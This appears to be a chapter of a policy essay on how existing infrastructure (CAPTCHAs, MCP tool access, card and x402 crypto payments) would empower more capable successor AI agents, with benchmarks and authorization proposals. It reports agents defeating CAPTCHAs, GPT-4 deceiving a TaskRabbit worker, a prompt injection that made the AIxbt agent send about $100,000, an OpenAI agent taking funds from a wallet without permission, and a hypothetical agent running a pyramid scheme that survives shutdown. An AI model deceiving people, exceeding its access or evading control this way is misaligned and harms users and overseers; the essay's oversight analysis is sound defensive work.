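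The rows don't form a trend, because the puzzles differ. In the 2025 baseline, each agent apparently went through the 20 types once, so o3's 40 percent may mean it solved only eight puzzles. Zhang and colleagues used far more puzzles, but their human score comes from two people. The makers of all three models have since released stronger ones.

Roundtable's figures look better for the models than a single puzzle would, because an agent could fail one and try another. On individual puzzles Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 47 percent of the simplest grids and none of those in which an object could spread over several squares. GPT-5 did worst largely because it deliberated for so long that the puzzles expired. (Roundtable sells a competing way to detect bots, so it has an interest in CAPTCHAs looking weak.)

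The 90 percent in June also applies only to easy conditions. When Song and colleagues surrounded the puzzles with distracting page content, Claude Opus 4.6 fell to 79 percent, and it scored 62 percent on harder versions of five puzzle types. Success dropped most, from 88 to 24 percent on the same eight puzzle types, when the test also checked how the agent had reached its answer, for instance whether it had dragged a piece along a plausible path. This check looks like a promising defence, but without a human comparison nobody can tell how many people it would also turn away.

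Another approach is to invent puzzles that models find difficult. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) report in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* that by February leading models solved 80 to 90 percent of "Bingo" puzzles, in which the player swaps two cells to complete a row. Bingo was one of the puzzle types in the baseline from nine months earlier. The researchers designed 27 new types, on which people scored close to 100 percent and the leading agents below 10. They had screened out candidates that models could already solve, so the low scores partly reflect this selection.

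The new types may not remain obstacles for long either. In September ByteDance's general model Seed-2.0-Pro scored 20.4 percent on 15 of them, according to the *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026). Those 15 could be easier than the full set, so the increase is at best weak evidence that models are improving.

The evidence on whether the newest models can solve CAPTCHAs is contradictory. In *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, Schneier (2026) writes, "It's hard to know what to believe right now." He discusses the transcript of the PyPI incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 could not decide which shape was the odd one out and took so long that the puzzle expired. He had also read unofficial reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had finished all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", a browser game in which one of his readers was stuck on level 4.

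The models' scores in the September comparison are close to 0.6, the unaided chance of passing each access step in the ten-step example. Infrastructure still made a large difference at that level in the example. But a CAPTCHA is only one part of gaining access, and agents vary in how well they handle the rest of an ordinary website.

### The cost of a million actions

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining CAPTCHA*, describes the premise of the CAPTCHA as economic. The site sets a task that is cheap for one person and expensive for anyone who wants to repeat it at machine speed. The same reasoning applies to forms and phone calls. If *N* is the number of successful actions someone wants, *c* the cost of each attempt and *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds, then

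total cost = N × c / p

Suppose a spammer wants to post a million messages that bring in an average of 5 cents each, or $50,000 in total. If a person earning $10 an hour has to spend two minutes on each message, each one costs about 33 cents. The campaign takes more than 33,000 hours, or about 17 years of full-time work.

| Cost per message | Total cost | Result for the spammer |
|---|---|---|
| 33 cents | $333,000 | Loses $283,000 |
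| 6 cents | $60,000 | Loses $10,000 |
| 4 cents | $40,000 | Gains $10,000 |
| 0.1 cents | $1,000 | Gains $49,000 |

When the cost falls from 33 cents to 6, nothing visible happens, because the campaign would still lose money. A further drop of 2 cents makes it profitable. A steady fall in cost can therefore produce the sudden loss of protection that Surden describes.

Better puzzle-solving can have the same effect. If each attempt costs 3 cents, raising an agent's pass rate from 40 to 80 percent cuts the cost of a successful message from 7.5 cents to 3.75 cents, which can turn a losing spam campaign into a profitable one. A site owner who checked only whether the CAPTCHA still stopped some agents would miss the change.

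Delays affect software differently than people because software can be copied. If an agent takes two minutes per message, a thousand copies would send a million messages in about 33 hours. The delay then matters mainly because it adds to the price of computing, unless the site also limits each account. With a cap of 100 messages a day per account, sending a million messages in a day would take 10,000 accounts, so the cap slows an agent only to the extent that opening accounts is difficult.

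### Whom friction stops and whom it burdens

A cost of 33 cents will not deter a thief who expects to take $5,000 from a single account. Such friction limits high-volume abuse but does much less to stop a patient attacker with a valuable target. Liu and colleagues argue that even a 50 percent pass rate is a critical failure, because one successful breach can expose sensitive data. That standard is reasonable for a site that guards private records with a CAPTCHA, though a CAPTCHA is the wrong tool for that purpose. The standard is too strict for spam, since AltaVista's filter was plainly worth having even though it let through a twentieth of the junk.

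CAPTCHAs also slow honest users. UNU cites research by the Baymard Institute in which people failed text CAPTCHAs on the first attempt 8.66 percent of the time, and nearly 30 percent when the CAPTCHAs were case-sensitive. At the lower rate, a million honest visits would lead to about 87,000 failed first attempts.

Obstacles like these can cause more trouble for disabled people. A picture puzzle shuts out a blind visitor unless the site offers an alternative, which is why GPT-4's excuse to the TaskRabbit worker was believable. A restaurant that takes bookings only by phone is difficult for a deaf customer. An agent could give these people the help they need, but not if the obstacle blocks all agents. This is a strong reason not to keep an obstacle just because it sometimes prevents abuse.

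Friction can also fail without anyone noticing. An agent that gets through a checkout or sign-up form looks like another customer, so the owner may learn of the problem only from later abuse. Honest visitors still have to solve a puzzle that no longer keeps many agents out.

### Replacing the obstacle with a narrower rule

Surden suggests that policymakers work out which obstacle a new technology lowers and what unwanted conduct that obstacle has been restraining. They can then look for another way to restrain that conduct, without keeping every old obstacle or limiting the technology's other uses. He wants them to do this before the technology is widespread, when they can add a safeguard alongside the old obstacle. He also sees a political advantage, since supporters can present the safeguard as continuing a protection people already had.

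When booking a restaurant table takes a three-minute call, few people reserve at ten places and choose between them on the night. Many more might do so once agents can book with no effort from the customer. Banning agents would help keep tables for people who turn up, but it would hurt deaf customers who rely on agents to book. A deposit, or a cap on each customer's open bookings, would address no-shows directly. Both would also keep working when a better model replaces the one in the agent, although a cap requires the restaurant to know whom the agent is acting for.

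Surden acknowledges that a narrower rule can be weaker than the obstacle it replaces, because people can break a law, whereas no onlooker could once see inside a closed bag. His principle of "least constraint" creates another problem, since it has society prevent only conduct it already knows to be undesirable. The three-minute call hindered every kind of mass booking, including kinds nobody had thought of, but a deposit hinders only no-shows. Anyone who expects more capable agents to find new forms of abuse therefore has a reason to keep some general obstacle to each action alongside the narrower rules.

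That cost could be set deliberately and adjusted. Ohm and Frankle mention proposals to combat spam, one of them from 1992, that would make the sender's computer do a little work for each message. A charge per message has a similar effect and is easier to calculate. If the spammer's other costs were close to zero, a charge of 1 cent would take $10,000 from the campaign and leave it profitable. A charge of 5 cents would wipe out the profit, but a legitimate user sending 30 messages a day would pay $1.50 a day.

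## Tool protocols and the change of model behind them

Connecting an agent to a new service used to take a programmer's time, another obstacle that unintentionally slowed agents down. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) removes much of that work. It also keeps the tools separate from the model, so an operator can replace the model and leave every connection in place.

### How a tool call works

MCP involves two programs besides the model. A server sits in front of a service, such as a weather database or a company's files, and offers it as a set of tools. A client is the part of the agent's own software that exchanges messages with servers. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the official specification, illustrates a call with a request for the weather in New York:

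1. The client asks the server for its tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs. One tool, get_weather, needs a location.
2. The client passes this list to the model along with the user's request. The model chooses get_weather and fills in "New York".
3. The client sends the call to the server.
4. The server runs the tool and returns the result, 72°F and partly cloudy. The client passes this to the model, which can answer the user or choose another tool.

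If a call fails because of an error the model could fix, the client should pass the error back to the model. In one example, the server rejects a past departure date and includes today's date in its message, so the model can correct the date and retry. A server can also pause a call to ask the user for input. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of the July 28 release, the database company Supabase wants to use this feature to have users confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data.

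The model uses the tools' descriptions to choose one for each request, so nobody has to make that choice beforehand. A better model may therefore get more out of the same list of tools without any change to the servers.

### The number of connections

If M agent applications each need a separate connection to each of N services, developers have to write M × N connections. With a shared protocol, each application needs one client and each service needs one server, so developers write only M + N components.

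| Applications (M) | Services (N) | Separate connections (M × N) | Shared protocol (M + N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 60 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 1,020 |

A protocol like this saves no work when it connects only two applications to two services, so it becomes worthwhile only once many developers use it. Many now do, and the July announcement reports close to half a billion downloads a month of the main MCP software kits, though that figure is for downloads rather than individual developers.

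The formula slightly overstates the protocol's benefit. It assumes one server per service, though several developers may publish competing servers for a popular service, and it treats every connection as the same amount of work. MCP also doesn't reduce the number of permissions, because the agent still needs permission to use each service.

### Where servers and clients check permission

Technical standards distinguish requirements, marked "must", from advice, marked "should", which a developer can set aside for a good reason. Under MCP's rules for tools, the server must check its inputs, control access and limit how often clients call its tools. The client also has requirements, such as not relying on an untrusted server's notes about how its tools behave. But the rules on human oversight are only advice. The client should ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show what it is about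 to send and keep a log. The specification also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but an application that never asks anyone for approval can still comply with MCP.

A server can control access with a token, a string of characters that works like a temporary key. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a client that calls a protected server without a token gets a refusal and directions for obtaining one. The client opens a browser window where the user approves the access, then attaches the token it receives to every later request. Each token covers certain scopes, such as reading files but not changing them. This procedure is optional, and a tool running on the user's own computer normally takes its credentials from the computer's settings instead.

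### What a new model inherits

The user grants access to the client, and the model plays no part in the exchange. Each request carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities. The Model Context Protocol (2026) list of changes in the July version says that clients should also identify themselves, and the announcement gives the example of an application called "my-app", version 1.0. A server can't tell from these fields which model chose the tool. Most of the agent's access therefore stays the same when an operator replaces the model.

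| What the weak agent had | Location | After the model changes |
|---|---|---|
| List of tools | Each server | The same list, if the authorisation is the same |
| Access tokens | Client | Work until they expire or someone revokes them |
| Refresh tokens, which fetch new access tokens | Client | Still work, if the service issued them |
| Credentials for local tools | User's computer | Still work |
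| Standing approvals, such as "don't ask again" | Client's settings | The client's developer decides |

The successor may inherit more permissions than the weak agent was still using. If a tool needs a scope that the token lacks, the client can ask for a new token, and the specification has the client request the old scopes too, so that it keeps them. Suppose an agent needed to read files in March, change them in April and delete some in May. A model installed in June could do all three on its first day, even if nobody expects to delete anything again.

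Companies can also set up access for whole groups of staff. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* describes a system in which an administrator authorises a connection once and employees receive it when they first log in, depending on their group in the company's directory. This saves setup work, but the people who use the agent may never have decided what it can reach.

Some events prompt a review, such as when a token expires, a tool needs a wider scope, or a server sends notice that its list of tools has changed. These events all concern access rather than the model, so the operator has to start any review after a change of model. Many operators probably do test a new model before relying on it, if only to see whether it works.

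How a review is organised can affect whether it catches a change of model. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents a framework for separating safer agents from riskier ones, which Singapore's government technology agency helped develop. The framework pays particular attention to the actions an agent can carry out by itself, such as running code or making payments. A list of those actions would look mostly the same after a change of model. The framework also examines the model as a component, so a careful reviewer would catch the change, but someone who only updated the list of actions could miss it.

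### Proposals for a fresh review

Tool policies typically control what an agent may do, but they don't settle whether an old permission should survive a change in the agent. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, try to fill that gap, and they count a switch of model or provider among the relevant changes. In their scheme, the user's grant fixes three things at the start:

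- a ceiling, which is the full set of effects the agent could ever have under this grant
- the part of that set that is active at first
- a transition envelope, which lists the changes in the agent that the grant survives.

Suppose a firm lets an agent read invoices. The ceiling also covers payments of up to $500, and the envelope covers minor updates from the same provider. If the agent does well, the firm can activate the payments. A monitor outside the agent's control applies a simple rule:

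active authority = proposed authority ∩ ceiling

The symbol ∩ means what the two sets have in common. The agent therefore cannot make a $5,000 payment, however good its record is. If the firm switches to another provider's model, the monitor suspends the whole grant, even if the agent was only about to read another invoice.

Zhang and Zhang prove that no change in the agent can take its effects beyond the ceilings users have set, provided the monitor checks every protected action and correctly bounds what each one can do. They say this doesn't make the new model acceptable or its actions welcome. In the earlier ten-step example, the successor did far better than the weak agent with the same access, so a ceiling high enough for the weak agent's work might not have stopped the successor. The envelope is more useful against that problem because it can force a decision about the model itself.

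*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar case. A trading firm replaces its agent's model with a less thoroughly assessed one, and the earlier test results no longer justify letting the agent trade. The system detects the change and reduces the agent's authority. The agent can still analyse securities and make recommendations, but it can't place orders. Another firm might allow practice trades, or real ones with human approval.

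Neither scheme is part of MCP, and both have a practical difficulty. If every update triggers a new approval, people will soon approve without reading. Zhang and Zhang avoid this by not requiring a new dialog after every update, but then someone has to decide in advance which updates are minor. Scores on a fixed set of tools show that a version number is a poor guide to which updates are minor.

### New models with the same tools

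*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tools the same and changes the model. It tested 20 models on the same 1,000 tasks, using 220 tools on 36 real MCP servers, with the same instructions and limit on calls. Human experts wrote the tasks, which don't name any tool. Each task offers the model between 6 and 37 tools, of which it needs only 2 to 8, and a reference solution takes about ten calls on average. Another model checked each final answer against a list of facts, and an answer passed if it covered at least 75 percent of them.

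| Developer | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 50.1% | GPT-5.4: 70.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5: about 70% | Claude Opus 4.7: 79.1% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro: about 70% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 78.2% |
| Z.AI | GLM-4.7: 58.1% | GLM-5.1: 75.6% |

Part of OpenAI's gain came from a newer model that actually used the tools. GPT-5.1 failed about 500 tasks, and in roughly 114 of them (23 percent) it never called a tool. GPT-5.4 failed about 9 tasks without calling a tool. The older model had all the access it needed but didn't use it in those tasks, which is a small-scale version of an infrastructure overhang.

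Small improvements can also add up over many calls, as in the ten-step example. Raising the success rate of each call from about 93 to 97 percent would, over ten calls, account for the whole difference between the two OpenAI models. The real tasks are less uniform than this example, and most failures across the 20 models came from misunderstanding the task, stopping early or misreading results, not from bad calls.

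GLM-5.1 has open weights, so a firm can download it and run it on its own machines. A firm that switched from GPT-5.1 to GLM-5.1 for that reason would have gained about 25 percentage points on this test, perhaps without thinking of the change as an upgrade.

*MCP-Atlas* is only half of the test for an overhang because nobody ran the same tasks without the tools. We therefore can't tell from the scores how much of each gain depended on the tools. The benchmark also measures whether a model finds the right facts, not whether it can do damage. The judging adds some uncertainty, as two other AI judges gave the same models scores that differed by 2 to 5 points.

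Results from different setups are harder to compare. In an early run by Scale AI, which helped create the test, GPT-4o passed 7.2 percent of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 passed 62.3 percent, well below the roughly 70 percent Opus 4.5 scored later. The *MCP Atlas Leaderboard* from CodingFleet, which sells access to models, lists Claude Opus 4.8 at about 78 percent in Z.AI's setup and 82.2 percent in Anthropic's, where the stronger Claude Fable 5 scored only 83.3 percent. Either additional ability now makes little difference to tasks of this kind, or scores are too near the test's limit to show the difference.

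### The growing stock of tools

*MCP-Atlas* uses a fixed set of tools, but the number of tools outside the laboratory is growing. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, used a language model to sort the tools into three kinds. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email. Human experts agreed with the model's classifications 81 percent of the time.

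Stein estimated use by counting monthly downloads from two public software registries. Action tools grew from 27 to 65 percent of downloads over the 16 months. Among tools from registered companies, their share grew from 21 to 71 percent. The change is mainly in what people download, because action tools make up only 36 percent of the tools developers have published.

General-purpose tools drove much of the increase. These tools work in open-ended settings, for example by controlling a web browser or running any code the agent writes. A narrow tool, by contrast, might only transfer one cryptocurrency. General-purpose tools rose from 41 to 50 percent of downloads, although their share of published servers stayed at about a fifth. Tools that can act made up 94 percent of these general-purpose downloads. Stein infers that the actions with the most potential for harm are happening in the least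 controlled environments.

Most of this activity is programming. Software and other IT work accounts for 67 percent of the tools and 90 percent of server downloads. Payments are a small exception, but the number of servers that can make them rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

AI also helps to write the tools. In January 2025, 6 percent of new servers showed signs of AI assistance in their first month, and by February 2026, 62 percent did. Anthropic's Claude Code accounted for more than two thirds of the AI-assisted servers. Stein looked for labelled traces, such as a credit to an AI assistant in the record of changes, so the method misses help that nobody labelled. But it also counts a server as AI-assisted if it has just one labelled change, which might be small.

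The usage figures need more caution. Only 3,854 of the servers had download data, and a download records an installation, not a tool call. Stein also counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has one tool that reads and nine that write, a person who installs it only to read adds nine uses of action tools to the total. The action share could therefore rise just because developers put more action tools on popular servers. The data also leave out many remote servers and the connections built into chatbots. Stein warns that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

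Even with those limits, the study is strong evidence that the range of available actions has grown quickly. The number of public tools rose about 36-fold between January 2025 and February 2026. But no single agent has all of these tools, and the actions available to a successor depend on which ones its operator has connected.

### Whether a shared protocol adds any power

A sceptic could say that MCP adds convenience but no new capability. Programs could already use any service with an API, and a capable model can write the code to do so. Stein's figures on AI assistance support this view. If AI helps to write most new servers, a successor that lacked a connection could probably write its own. If so, the fifth premise of the overhang argument looks weak for the connections themselves.

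Code that calls a company's payroll system still needs a valid token, which programming skill alone can't produce. MCP affects this kind of access indirectly, by making services easier to connect. A firm that might connect three services to its agent when each takes a programmer a week might connect thirty when an administrator can approve each one in a few minutes. The next model would then start with thirty sets of credentials. The growth in downloads that Stein reports, from 80,000 a month to 14 million in just over a year, is consistent with this, but better models would also have increased demand for tools.

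### One place to log and refuse calls

The shared format also helps companies control what agents do. A firm that might otherwise need 500 ways to record and block calls across 500 separate connections can use MCP to route requests through a gateway, a program that inspects traffic on its way to the servers. Since the July version, every request over the web must include its operation and tool in a header, so the gateway can check them without opening the rest of the message. Before that, the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project that supports MCP, saw no clean way to authorise a specific call by a specific agent for a specific user.

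Checking individual calls matters because a valid token doesn't establish that any particular call should go ahead. *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec*, by the chief executive of a company that sells software for such checks, contrasts a tool that reads a support ticket with tools that issue a refund or delete a database table. The same token might allow all three, but a gateway could let the first through and hold the others for approval. A firm that changes models could, for example, let the new one read tickets from its first day but require approval for every refund until staff have watched it work for a month. The firm would have to tell the gateway that the model had changed, since the standard request doesn't identify the model.

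General-purpose tools make this harder. A refund tool's name indicates roughly what a call will do, but there is almost no way to tell from the name of a tool that runs code. Stein points out that a browser tool can download either a file someone needs or malware. If half of downloads are for tools like these, a gateway that relies on names will often have to block useful work or let unknown actions through. The gateway can also check only the traffic that passes through it, and a tool on the user's computer may bypass it.

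The July version also makes record-keeping harder. It abolished sessions, which used to tie a series of calls together, so that any copy of a server can handle any request. The Agentic AI Foundation acknowledges that no single component now has access to a whole interaction, and expects that each call will have to carry evidence of what happened. The same version adopted a standard for tracing requests across systems, according to the AI Alliance, an industry group. This should help firms that choose to use it.

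Even with a complete log, deciding which calls to refuse would still not be easy. An agent might have permission to read a customer list and to send email. Both calls could pass a gateway that checks calls one at a time, even though together they could leak the list. Zhang and Zhang exclude this problem from their proof and leave it to separate controls on information flow. A more capable agent could deliberately find the kind of combination that a weak agent might make by accident.

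## Payments by card and by cryptocurrency wallet

A tool connection lets an agent use a service, but many services charge for each use. An agent can pay in two main ways. In a delegated payment, it spends from a person's or firm's account within limits set by the owner. A permissionless payment usually means sending cryptocurrency from a digital wallet, and it needs no account, identity check or approval from an intermediary. A successor could inherit either way of paying, but which companies could stop it from spending would depend on the method.

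### What the cardholder signs

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets an agent prove that its owner authorised a purchase. It does this with digital signatures, which a signer creates with a private key and anyone can check with the matching public key. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls the documents signed this way mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the shop. A payment mandate covers how it may pay and goes to the companies that handle the money.

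If the user is present, they simply sign the finished order. If not, they sign conditions in advance. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of someone who wants two concert tickets near the stage for no more than $1,000. The purchase would go as follows:

1. The agent drafts "open" mandates, which state conditions such as the budget and the permitted cards but don't name a particular order.
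2. The user reads the conditions on a trusted screen, which runs ordinary code and not a language model, and approves them with a fingerprint, for example. The screen's software signs the mandates, and the user can leave.
3. When tickets go on sale, the agent puts together an order. The seller signs it, which fixes the contents and the price.
4. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that exact order with its own key and sends them along with the open ones.
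5. The credential provider, the company that supplies the user's payment details, checks the payment against the user's limits and issues a token that stands in for the card.
6. The seller checks the order against the user's conditions, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to that order.

The companies in the last two steps, and the card network if it takes part, must reject a mandate that fails their check. Any company involved, including the bank that issued the card, can also challenge a payment, which sends the user to a banking app or website to confirm it. A seller who isn't sure what the user wanted can bring the user back to approve the order.

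AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker, so these checks have to run in ordinary code, even when the seller uses an AI agent of its own. A pair of tickets for $1,200 fails the check however persuasive the agent is. An earlier incident shows why it matters to keep the check outside the agent. OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs for a Washington Post journalist without first asking him to confirm, as Denton recounts in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*

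In AP2, one company can play several or all of the roles, and the checks are then less independent than the list suggests. In one version of the scheme, the agent's provider signs with its own key instead of the user's, so the shop must trust the provider. The agent may reuse an open mandate for a second order only if the seller or payment company has rejected the first. A credential provider that tracks used mandates can enforce this rule, but one that relies on the agent to obey it could pay twice.

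An open mandate names the agent's public key, so a successor model could use the mandate if the operator kept the key. AP2 recommends that each mandate expire as soon as the task allows. If operators follow this advice, a model installed next month would inherit very little spending authority from this month's ticket purchase, much less than it would from a virtual card with a standing monthly limit.

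### Getting access to the card networks

Anyone can read AP2's specification, but a company needs permission to let its agents use real cards. Visa requires a provider to complete its approval process and register the agent. Registration lets Visa check the agent's signature when the agent asks for card details. The provider's enrolment request includes its legal name, website and a business number, such as a tax number. Connecting to the test system takes about ten business days, and Visa must approve each further stage. A smaller provider can join through an intermediary that manages these steps. The cardholder also has to set up a passkey, a login credential tied to their device.

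When the agent makes a purchase, Visa issues payment credentials for a specific amount and shop. It then checks the shop's charge against those credentials, and the credentials against the user's original instruction. Mastercard (2025) launched its own agent programme, Agent Pay, in April 2025, which also uses agent-specific tokens. For a longer job, the owner can approve the agent's whole plan once by setting a spending limit, as a coffee shop does in Mastercard's *Agent Pay for Machines*.

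An agent acting alone would have difficulty meeting these conditions for joining a card network, because it has no tax number or legal name. The conditions do less to restrain a stronger successor, since they mostly concern the provider and the cardholder. A provider could meet all of them with a weak model and later install a stronger one. Visa also publishes instructions that help coding agents write code to connect to its systems, which reduces the technical work but doesn't remove the required approvals.

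### One x402 payment, step by step

The x402 protocol takes its name from a status code that web servers rarely used, 402, or "Payment Required". It belongs to the same set as the familiar 404 for a missing page. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, explain the signing and relaying. If an agent wants to buy a weather record, for example, the payment works like this:

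1. The agent requests the record from a server.
2. The server replies with code 402 and the payment terms, including the price.
3. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer that amount from its wallet to the seller, attaches it to the request and tries again.
4. A facilitator, a company that relays payments, checks the authorisation and submits the transfer to a blockchain. This is called settlement. The facilitator also pays the blockchain's fee, known as gas.
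5. The server delivers the record.

The wallet is essentially a pair of keys. Its address comes from the public key, and whoever has the private key can spend the money. The usual currency is USDC, a dollar stablecoin issued by the company Circle.

| | Delegated card payment | USDC payment through x402 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The bank knows the cardholder, and the network may register the agent | A wallet address, with no name required |
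| Approval | The user signs the order or its conditions | Whoever has the wallet's key signs |
| Limit | Set by the owner and checked by other companies | The wallet's balance, plus any limits in the wallet's software |
| Power to block | Bank, network, credential provider, processor and seller | Seller, facilitator and Circle |

A wallet that contains $50 is less safe than a card with a $50 limit, because the wallet can also receive money. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) mentions an agent called Terminal of Truths, whose promotion of a novelty token raised the value of its holdings to over $1 million. A successor with good ideas for earning money could therefore raise its own spending limit, whereas only the owner can raise the limit on a card.

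Many newer products combine the two kinds of payment. Mastercard's Jorn Lambert told Roberts that the company built its tool on x402, which he described as a messaging language that works with cards as well as stablecoins. Google provides sample code for an AP2 purchase that settles through x402. Amazon Web Services has added budget and time limits to agents' payments, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026). Whether an x402 payment is permissionless therefore depends on what the payer settles in and whose approval the payer needs.

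### Marino and Juels on new kinds of harm

Marino and Juels argue that cryptocurrency gives agents ways to cause harm that ordinary money does not. They begin with four properties of blockchains. "Sovereignty" means no bank or government controls the system, and "immutability" means nobody can normally change or reverse what it records. "Pseudonymity" means accounts are identified by addresses rather than people's names. The fourth property is that two parties can do business without trusting each other by using a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain that holds money and pays it out automatically.

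From these properties they derive three kinds of harm:

- Autonomy, which follows from sovereignty and immutability. Once an agent starts causing harm, there may be nobody who can halt its payments or remove its contracts.
- Anonymity, which follows from pseudonymity. Investigators may be unable to tell which agent was responsible, or whether it was an agent at all.
- Automaticity, which follows from trustless transactions. An agent can recruit helpers more easily because the contract guarantees their payment, and the helpers need not know that they are working for an AI.

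The main example is an agent whose owner tells it to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit. The agent launches a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme. Switching off the agent doesn't end the fraud, because the contract keeps taking money from new victims.

They also cite real incidents. An agent named Lobstar Wilde meant to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. In another case, an attacker slipped commands to an agent called AIxbt, which then sent the attacker about $100,000 in ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. Both cases fit the claim about immutability, because a bank could often have reversed such a transfer. But neither agent was trying to hide or avoid control. Their owners had given them access to far more money than their tasks needed, and a modest cap on each payment would have prevented the first loss and at least slowed the second.

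Both losses also happened because the agents were weak. A more capable model would probably be less likely to add three zeros to a tip, and it might be harder to trick. But the pyramid scheme requires skill, so a more capable successor would be better at it. Early losses with weak agents are therefore a poor guide to the more serious risk from stronger ones.

A research model at OpenAI came closer to deliberate misuse on June 26, 2026. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the model was working on a crypto trading app and needed tokens to pay fees on an Ethereum test network. It failed to get free ones, so it used a funded wallet without permission. The tokens had little real value, but the same conduct could have worked with real money because a blockchain checks whether a signature is valid, not whether the signer had permission.

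Marino and Juels argue that AI agents do more than replace the criminal in familiar cryptocurrency crimes, because they can operate in large numbers, make mistakes and pursue goals their developers did not intend. This argument is fair about scale but less convincing about whether the harms are "categorically" new. Marino and Juels also concede that stablecoin issuers and exchanges have some control, and that part of Ethereum's history has been reversed at least once.

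They also point out that an agent nobody has equipped for cryptocurrency might learn to use it anyway with public software libraries, which weakens the overhang argument. Generating a pair of keys requires no one's consent, so a capable successor would hardly need special infrastructure to get a wallet. The x402 protocol adds sellers who accept payment automatically, but the agent would still have to obtain money first.

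### How much agents pay through x402

Blockchains are public, so anyone can count x402 payments. It is hard to tell which payments agents made, because an ordinary script can follow the same steps and leave the same record.

In *Who's Actually Paying?*, a study for the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) found that known x402 facilitators had settled about $52.7 million since May 2025. They did so in 198.9 million transactions on the Base, Solana and Polygon blockchains, an average of 26 cents each. Hodge first removed payments unlikely to be commerce: payments from an address to itself, bulk flows from one or two payers, and payments to sellers with fewer than ten different buyers. This left $25.62 million, about half the total.

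Hodge then applied two tests to what was left. The loose test counts a payer as a possible agent if a facilitator sent its payments and those payments varied in amount and averaged less than a dollar. Payers that meet this test account for 7.5 percent of the money, or about $1.9 million. The strict test also requires that the pattern last for months and that the payer either appear in a public ERC-8004 registry or have paid more than one seller. Payers that meet the strict test account for only 0.6 percent, or about $154,000.

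Both tests assume that an agent tries different services at different prices. An agent that buys the same weather record every hour would count as a script, as Hodge acknowledges, so even the 7.5 percent could be too low. A script that buys varied data could also count as an agent.

Ling and colleagues examined whether the money went to anyone independent of the payer. They collected data on 280 days of payments on Base, from September 2025 to June 2026, and counted a transfer only if it carried the right marker and came through a known facilitator. They then traced where each wallet's money came from and where it went after the seller received it. For example, if many wallets had the same unusual source of funds, they put those wallets and the source in one cluster.

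| Category | Meaning | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet pays itself, or all the money circulates in a closed cluster | 21.20% | 54.08% |
| Internal | Payer and seller are in the same cluster, but some money leaves it | 63.78% | 16.82% |
| Unattributed | The money reaches someone outside any known cluster | 15.02% | 29.09% |

The operator lnpay is an example of the internal category. One source funded 337 wallets with either $40 or $50 each. The wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address. That address received roughly $416,000 and sent 98 percent of it back to the original source. Ling and colleagues did not call these payments fictitious, because a little money left the cluster. They also acknowledge that an internal cluster could belong to a legitimate company that manages wallets for many customers.

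Faking payments like these costs the faker almost nothing because the facilitator pays the gas fees. Reproducing all 136.7 million payments would cost facilitators about $356,000, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. There is also an incentive to fake them, because public rankings list services by number of payments and some tokens are marketed on payment volume.

Ling and colleagues conclude that the genuine economy on Base was worth between $188,000 and $20.3 million over the period. The lower figure covers unattributed money that was shown to reach a service in Coinbase's public catalogue, and the higher one covers everything they could not show to be fictitious. The lower figure is close to Hodge's $154,000, probably by coincidence, because one measures independent sellers and the other measures payers that behave like agents.

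Both studies give reason to doubt larger claims. In October, *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported a count by the analysis firm Chainalysis of more than 138 million payments on Base. Ling and colleagues had found almost as many by June. If the two counts cover mostly the same payments, most of the "shopping spree" was wallets paying themselves or others in their own cluster.

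### Why the payer is hard to identify

According to Hodge, nobody can easily say who is responsible for an agent's payment. Registries let someone claim to own an agent's address, but claims are voluntary and unverified, and most participants don't make them. In addition, no human approves an x402 payment, so there is no natural place for a confirmation step or a review queue.

The third reason is that agents make many tiny payments. Banks design their alerts for people, who make fewer and larger ones. At the average of 26 cents, an agent could spend $10,000 in about 38,000 payments, none of which would look large. An alert based on the number of payments would flag nearly every busy program. TRM Labs sells monitoring software, so it has a commercial interest in this point, but the reasoning is sound.

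### What low use implies about an overhang

Low use is consistent with an overhang, because payment systems would probably see little use if they arrived before agents were good enough to need them. Payment systems that nobody wants would also see little use, and the totals aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

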